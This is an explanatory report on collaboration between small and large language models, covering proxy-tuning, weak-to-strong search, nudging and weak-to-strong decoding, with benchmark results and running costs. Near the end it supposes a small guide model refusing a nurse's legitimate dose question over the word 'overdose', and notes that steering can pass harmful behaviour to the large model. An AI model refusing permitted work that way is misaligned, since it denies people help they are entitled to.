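The benefit of the notes depended on the size of the small model. On counting and probability problems, full notes from the 32-billion-parameter model raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 59.9% to 67.1%, a 7-billion-parameter model from 76.0% to 82.5%, and a 14-billion-parameter model only from 80.0% to 80.4%. The large model alone scored 82.1%. The smallest model couldn't make full use of the notes, and the 14-billion-parameter model had little to gain because it already scored close to the large model.

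### Mistakes that go unnoticed

Every signal for switching can miss an error. A small model that makes a mistake without writing "wait" gets no help from Speculative Thinking. A confident wrong step can pass SMART's confidence check and cause errors in later steps. When the large model replaces a later step, it keeps all the earlier steps, including any mistakes in them. Of the 827 problems that *Tandem* got wrong, 460 went wrong because the large model stopped too soon.

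Another 310 went wrong because it stopped too late, meaning the small model had the right answer with fewer notes. Some of these are probably luck, since four attempts at a problem give four chances to guess correctly. But more guidance isn't always better, and a perfect method for deciding when to stop would sometimes withhold it.

*Beyond Tokens* (2026) argues that judges' scores and fixed cue words are both prone to error, and instead uses the large model's internal states to compare the two models' reasoning. Customers of black-box models don't have access to those states.

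One example from the RelayLLM paper shows how a shared solution can look successful when its reasoning is wrong. The problem describes a list of positive integers that add up to 30. The single most common number is 9, and the median is a whole number that isn't in the list. The problem asks for the sum of the squares of the numbers in the list.

The small model first wrote that the median must be larger than every number in the list, which is impossible. It then requested 300 tokens. The large model didn't correct the claim and made its own mistake by taking the middle number of an unsorted list as the median. The small model's final list was 9, 9, 1, 3 and 8, and it wrote that the median, 3, wasn't in the list.

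Their squares add up to 236, which happens to be the right answer. The correct list is 5, 7, 9 and 9, which has a median of 8 and the same sum of squares. A test that checks only the final answer counts this as a success, and Huang and colleagues present it as an example of a useful call. It would be a failure for a homework site or an engineer who reads the working. COPE's cascade avoids this danger because its large model never reads the small model's text.

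### Time lost to rereading and to the network

Switching between models also takes time, because the model taking over has to read what the other has written. Yang and colleagues timed a 32-billion-parameter model at 0.09 seconds to write one token and 0.15 seconds to read 250 new ones. This delay is small compared with the time the model takes to write a long passage. They calculated that the system would run at about 97 tokens a second, against 32 for the large model alone, but they assumed that reading any amount of text takes as long as writing one token. They didn't time the complete system, and the RelayLLM paper gives no running times.

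Frequent checks by the large model use more computation than its share of the final tokens suggests. *MentorCollab* has the large model predict a word at a quarter of all positions, which takes about a quarter as many large-model passes as having it write the whole answer, even if the small model writes nearly all of it. Both models must also stay in memory, and the large model's graphics processors sit idle between checks unless they handle other users' requests.

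A network between the models adds a delay to every exchange. Suppose the small model runs on a phone, the large one runs in a data centre, and a round trip takes 0.1 seconds. For a 400-token answer, speculative decoding at 3.4 tokens per pass would need about 119 exchanges, adding 12 seconds. *MentorCollab* would need about 100 for its checks alone, adding 10 seconds. One RelayLLM call would add 0.1 seconds, and three stages of notes in *Tandem* would add 0.3. Systems that switch models every few words work best with both models on the same hardware, while systems that make one long request for help can run over a network with little delay.

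## Can a small aligned model steer a larger untrained one as it writes?

Most of the systems in the last section pair two models that have both learned to answer questions. A small model can also help a large model that hasn't learned this to respond like an assistant. A base model is a large language model that has so far only learned to continue text from a vast collection of documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, as a quiz book would.

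In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) gave the base version of Llama-2-70B a puzzle in which Doxa eats one slice of apple, her sister eats one more than Doxa, and her brother eats one more than the sister. The model answered "1 + 1 + 1 = 3 slices" and then repeated the question. When a small assistant model supplied a few words of the answer, the base model worked through the steps, correctly answered six and stopped.

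Developers normally turn a base model into an assistant by training it further on good answers and on people's preferences between answers. They call this alignment, which here means little more than following instructions helpfully and declining harmful requests. Aligning a large model takes a lot of computing time. According to Fei and colleagues, one stage of aligning the 405-billion-parameter Tulu 3 took 11,776 hours of H100 GPU time. A small model needs far less, so researchers have looked for ways to transfer its alignment to larger models.

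### Proxy-tuning: adding the effect of training

Before a language model chooses a word, it gives every word in its vocabulary a score. The probability of a word is proportional to e^score. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, run three models at once and combine their scores:

new score = large base model + (small tuned model − small untuned model)

The two small models are the same model before and after alignment. Subtracting the earlier version's predictions from the later one's leaves the effect of the training and removes much of what the small model had already learned, including its mistakes.

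Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the next word is "Canberra", "Sydney" or "What", which would start another quiz question. These scores are invented:

| Next word | Large base model | Small tuned model | Small untuned model | Difference | New score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 (24%) | 2 (24%) | 1 | +1 | 4 | 67% |
| Sydney | 2 (9%) | 3 (67%) | 2 | +1 | 3 | 24% |
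| What | 4 (67%) | 1 (9%) | 3 | −2 | 2 | 9% |

The large model alone would probably generate another question, and the small tuned model alone would probably output "Sydney". Combining them favours "Canberra". The small model gave Sydney a higher probability than Canberra both before and after training, so this bias cancels out. Multiplying the two models' probabilities, as in the earlier example of the clinic's letters, would have kept it.

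Liu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 pair to steer the 70-billion-parameter base model, and compared the result with the 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had aligned directly:

| Test (%) | Small tuned model | Large base model | Large model, steered | Large model, directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (open-ended requests, win rate) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
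| ToxiGen (toxic replies, lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA (misleading questions), multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

The paper reports that steering closed an average of 88% of the gap between the base model and the directly tuned one, though results varied widely between tests. Steering closed only 53% of the gap on school maths, but it did better than direct tuning on written TruthfulQA answers, which counts as closing more than 100%.

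The method worked less well for programming. On one test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Python solved 53.6% of the problems by itself. Using it to steer the 70-billion-parameter base model solved 50.6%, and a directly trained model of that size solved 67.6%. The small model's specialised training helped more than the large model's general knowledge, so combining them did not improve on the small model alone.

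Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, used the same formula with a pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models to make a 32-billion-parameter model reason at length. Steering raised the large model's average accuracy on six tests of maths, science and programming from 35.0% to 42.5%, closing 30% of the gap to a model of the same size trained directly for long reasoning, which averaged 60.2%. On the AIME 2025 maths problems, the steered model scored 19.2%, barely more than the 18.8% of the small guide alone.

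### Weak-to-strong search: ranking the large model's drafts

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same difference between a tuned and an untuned small model, but does not change the large model's word probabilities. The large model writes several possible continuations, and the small pair ranks them by how much more likely each one is under the tuned model than under the untuned one.

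Suppose a customer asks for a refund. The tuned model gives the continuation "I can help you with that" a probability of 2%, and the untuned model gives it 0.5%. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, which is 4, so the score is about 1.4. For "You should have read the terms", the probabilities are 0.1% and 0.4%, which gives a score of about −1.4, so the program keeps the first continuation.

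In a typical setting, the program holds four partial answers, has the large model extend each one in four ways by five tokens, and keeps the best four of the 16 results. It repeats this until the answer is complete.

A pair of GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters steered models of up to 8 billion parameters in writing summaries, and the results nearly matched those of direct tuning. Zhou and colleagues also steered large models that were already assistants, testing them on the 805 requests in AlpacaEval 2. An AI judge compared each answer with GPT-4 Turbo's, with a correction for length. A 7-billion-parameter pair, whose tuned model won only about 10% of these comparisons, raised the win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9% and that of GPT-3.5, a black-box model, from 16.0% to 20.1%. The researchers had no directly tuned large model for comparison on this test because they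 could not reproduce the small models' exact training on a large one.

### Nudging: a word where the large model hesitates

Nudging needs only a large base model and a small aligned one. The large model writes until the probability of its most likely next word falls below a threshold, usually 30% or 40%. The small model then writes one word, and the large model continues. The small model also determines when the answer is finished.

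A base model's uncertainty is a useful signal because it occurs where alignment would change the text. When Fei and colleagues compared Llama-2-70B with its aligned version on school maths, the base model's confidence fell below 50% at only 11% of positions, but these included more than 80% of the places where the two models clearly differed. The small model should also insert whole words, because when it supplied only the token "Sure", the large model tended to complete it as "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer.

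This table gives average accuracy over 11 tests, mostly of reasoning and general knowledge:

| Model family (large, small) | Large base model | Small aligned model | Large model, nudged | Large model, directly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B, 7B) | 33.8% | 42.5% | 57.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-2 (27B, 2B) | 12.4% | 55.7% | 70.3% | 74.4% |
| OLMo (7B, 1B) | 28.9% | 31.3% | 40.8% | 39.2% |

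The nudged Llama-2 model's lead over the directly aligned one depends on two puzzles, joining the last letters of words and tracking which side of a coin is up as people flip it or leave it alone. The aligned model did poorly on both, often answering that the coin had a 50% chance of landing either way. Without these puzzles, nudging averages 60.0% and direct alignment 61.6%. That is still very good for a method that took only about a tenth of the words from the small model.

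Nudging did worse with Llama 3. On school maths, the 70-billion-parameter base model scored 68.5% with help from the aligned 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 73.3% alone. The large model scored 82.8% when aligned directly. Fei and colleagues explain that Meta's later training of Llama 3 also taught maths, programming and reasoning, so the small model had learned skills that the large model could not gain from a few inserted words.

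Tests on other recent models gave similar results. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, used guide models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to steer base models of 8 to 9 billion. On 100 school maths problems, the steered models scored between 27% and 67%, depending on the pair, while directly aligned versions of the base models scored 86% or 87%. On several of the paper's six tests, some pairs did worse than the base model alone.

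Pairs usually did worse when the small model supplied more than about 20% of the tokens. Gan and colleagues think the small model often struggles at the same points as the large one, and that its bad suggestions then make the next words harder, which triggers more suggestions. Limiting the small model to 15% of the tokens made results even worse because it removed good suggestions as well as bad ones.

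The paper proposes blending the two models' probabilities at uncertain points, with more weight on the more confident model. Its headline gain of "up to 50%" is a rise from 10 to 15 correct answers on 100 safety prompts. On the full set of safety prompts, the same pair scored 90% with or without blending. On the full set of school maths problems, blending made no difference for any of the three pairs tested.

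### Weak-to-strong decoding: a good opening

The fourth method uses the small model mainly at the start of a response. Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun is Half Done*, found that base models rarely produce the kind of opening people prefer, but continue well once they have one. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Pilot-3B, on people's general preferences, using about 31,000 prompts, none of them maths or programming tasks.

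Pilot-3B drafts an answer, and the large base model computes the probability of each token, much as in speculative decoding. The large model takes over when the geometric mean of its probabilities for the last six tokens reaches 80%. Five tokens at 90% and one at 50% have a mean of 82%, so the large model takes over. With four at 90% and two at 50%, the mean is 74%, and Pilot-3B keeps writing.

With Llama-3-70B as the base model, the opening raised the TruthfulQA score from 48.7% to 87.9%. The share of replies that beat a reference answer on a test of harmlessness and helpfulness rose from 60.4% to 96.5%. The score on school maths stayed at 82.2%, while the same preference training had made the small model worse at maths and programming.

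The comparison leaves out a directly aligned model of the same size. On AlpacaEval 2, the method raised Llama-3-70B's score from 2.5% to 20.1%, higher than any other lightweight method Song and colleagues tried. But Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Meta's aligned version, scored 34.4% on the same test without steering in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

### Newer methods steer fewer words

Work in 2026 has mostly tried to choose better moments for the small model to intervene. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* studied a guide with only 4 million parameters that accepts or rejects each word the large model proposes. For most words, the guide's choice was close to a coin toss. The paper's system, TUSA, multiplies the guide's confidence by the rarity of the proposed word, and uses the guide only when the product is high compared with those of recent words. A guide that is 95% sure gets about 100 times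 the confidence score of one that is 55% sure, and common words such as "the" score close to zero.

TUSA skipped about half of the checks, and an AI judge usually preferred its answers overall to those of the method that checks every word. The abstract reports a gain of up to 15.6% in safety preference, but that figure averages a 36.2-point rise in helpfulness and a 5.5-point fall in harmlessness. Across the three Mistral models in the study, harmlessness fell in eight of nine comparisons with the method that checks every word. Steering less often seems to have made these models more helpful but somewhat less harmless.

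*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) also reports that a much smaller guide can steer a large model well, often best when it acts at even fewer points than a guide close to the large model's size would. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) extends the approach beyond text to flow models, which are widely used to generate images.

*LLMdoctor* (2026) has the strongest recent result for steering compared with direct tuning. A 70-billion-parameter model steered by a 7-billion-parameter guide won 82.5% of comparisons with a fixed 7-billion-parameter model, while a directly tuned large model won 82.0%. The difference is about four of the 805 requests, so the two methods performed about equally well. The opponent was a tenth of the large model's size, which makes this an easier test than beating GPT-4 Turbo.

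### What the large model has to reveal

These methods differ in how much access they need and what they cost to run:

| Method | When the small model acts | Needed from the large model | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy-tuning | Every word | Scores for the whole vocabulary | 25% slower (1.5B pair, 32B model) |
| Weak-to-strong search | Every few words | Only the text it writes | About 16 times as much text, at the setting above |
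| Nudging | Where the large model is unsure | Probability of its top word | About 15% more time |
| Weak-to-strong decoding | The opening | Probabilities for the drafted text | Between 16% less and 3% more time per token |

All four also need the large model to continue a partly written answer, which commercial services may not allow. When Liu and colleagues tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, the service returned only the five most likely words and always started a new reply, so they could test only one-word answers to multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on recent news rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, using a small model trained on articles found by searching for the test questions. A developer with this little access may do better by putting advice in the prompt.

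Adding scores also requires the models to split text into the same tokens. Zhang and colleagues worked around this by matching each token to the most similar one in the other vocabulary, and their Qwen guide improved models from three other families. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) has the models predict the next byte instead, since bytes do not depend on a model's vocabulary. With this method, a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo models steered Llama-3.1-8B to better results than either the base Llama model or the small tuned model achieved alone. Weak-to-strong search avoids the problem because it passes ordinary text between the models.

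Steering saves the cost of training but adds to the cost of every answer. At an assumed $3 an hour, the 11,776 processor hours for Tulu 3 would cost about $35,000. If steering added 15% to the cost of running a model, the extra cost would exceed that amount once the base running cost passed about $235,000. Steering therefore suits experiments, rarely used models and teams that cannot train a large model.

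### Long answers, style and judgement

Methods that act throughout an answer can affect long texts. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 tokens, and the steered model kept checking and revising its work, although it sometimes failed to recover from a wrong assumption. A small model that writes only the opening has less control over what follows. In Song and colleagues' tests, AlpacaEval 2 scores improved considerably when stricter rules made Pilot-3B write more before handing over to the large model. Pilot-3B could draft up to 512 tokens, the maximum length of an answer in most of their tests, so it may have written all of some answers credited to the large model.

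Much of what the small models change is style. Fei and colleagues found that the words the small model inserted were mostly formatting or phrases such as "Great" and "Here", while the large model supplied most of the facts and reasoning. In proxy-tuning, the words whose probability rose the most typically appeared in phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "I cannot provide". Proxy-tuning also changed how the large model set up its calculations. It raised the probability of the chosen words by an average of 13 percentage points on the left side of an equation, which sets out the calculation, and by 6 on the right, which gives the result.

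For harmful requests, style and judgement are hard to separate. Whether a model refuses often depends on the first few words of its reply, so a small model can make a large one decline hateful prompts, as the ToxiGen results show. But the small model also influences which requests get declined, and it may misread one that the large model would have understood. A nurse asking about the maximum dose of a drug could get a refusal because the small model reacted to the word "overdose" and missed the context.

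When Liu and colleagues steered more strongly, by increasing the weight on the difference between the small models' outputs, answers to misleading questions became steadily more truthful. Beyond a fairly low weight, they also became less informative, perhaps because the model declined to answer more often. Steering can also make the large model behave more harmfully if the small model has learned harmful behaviour.
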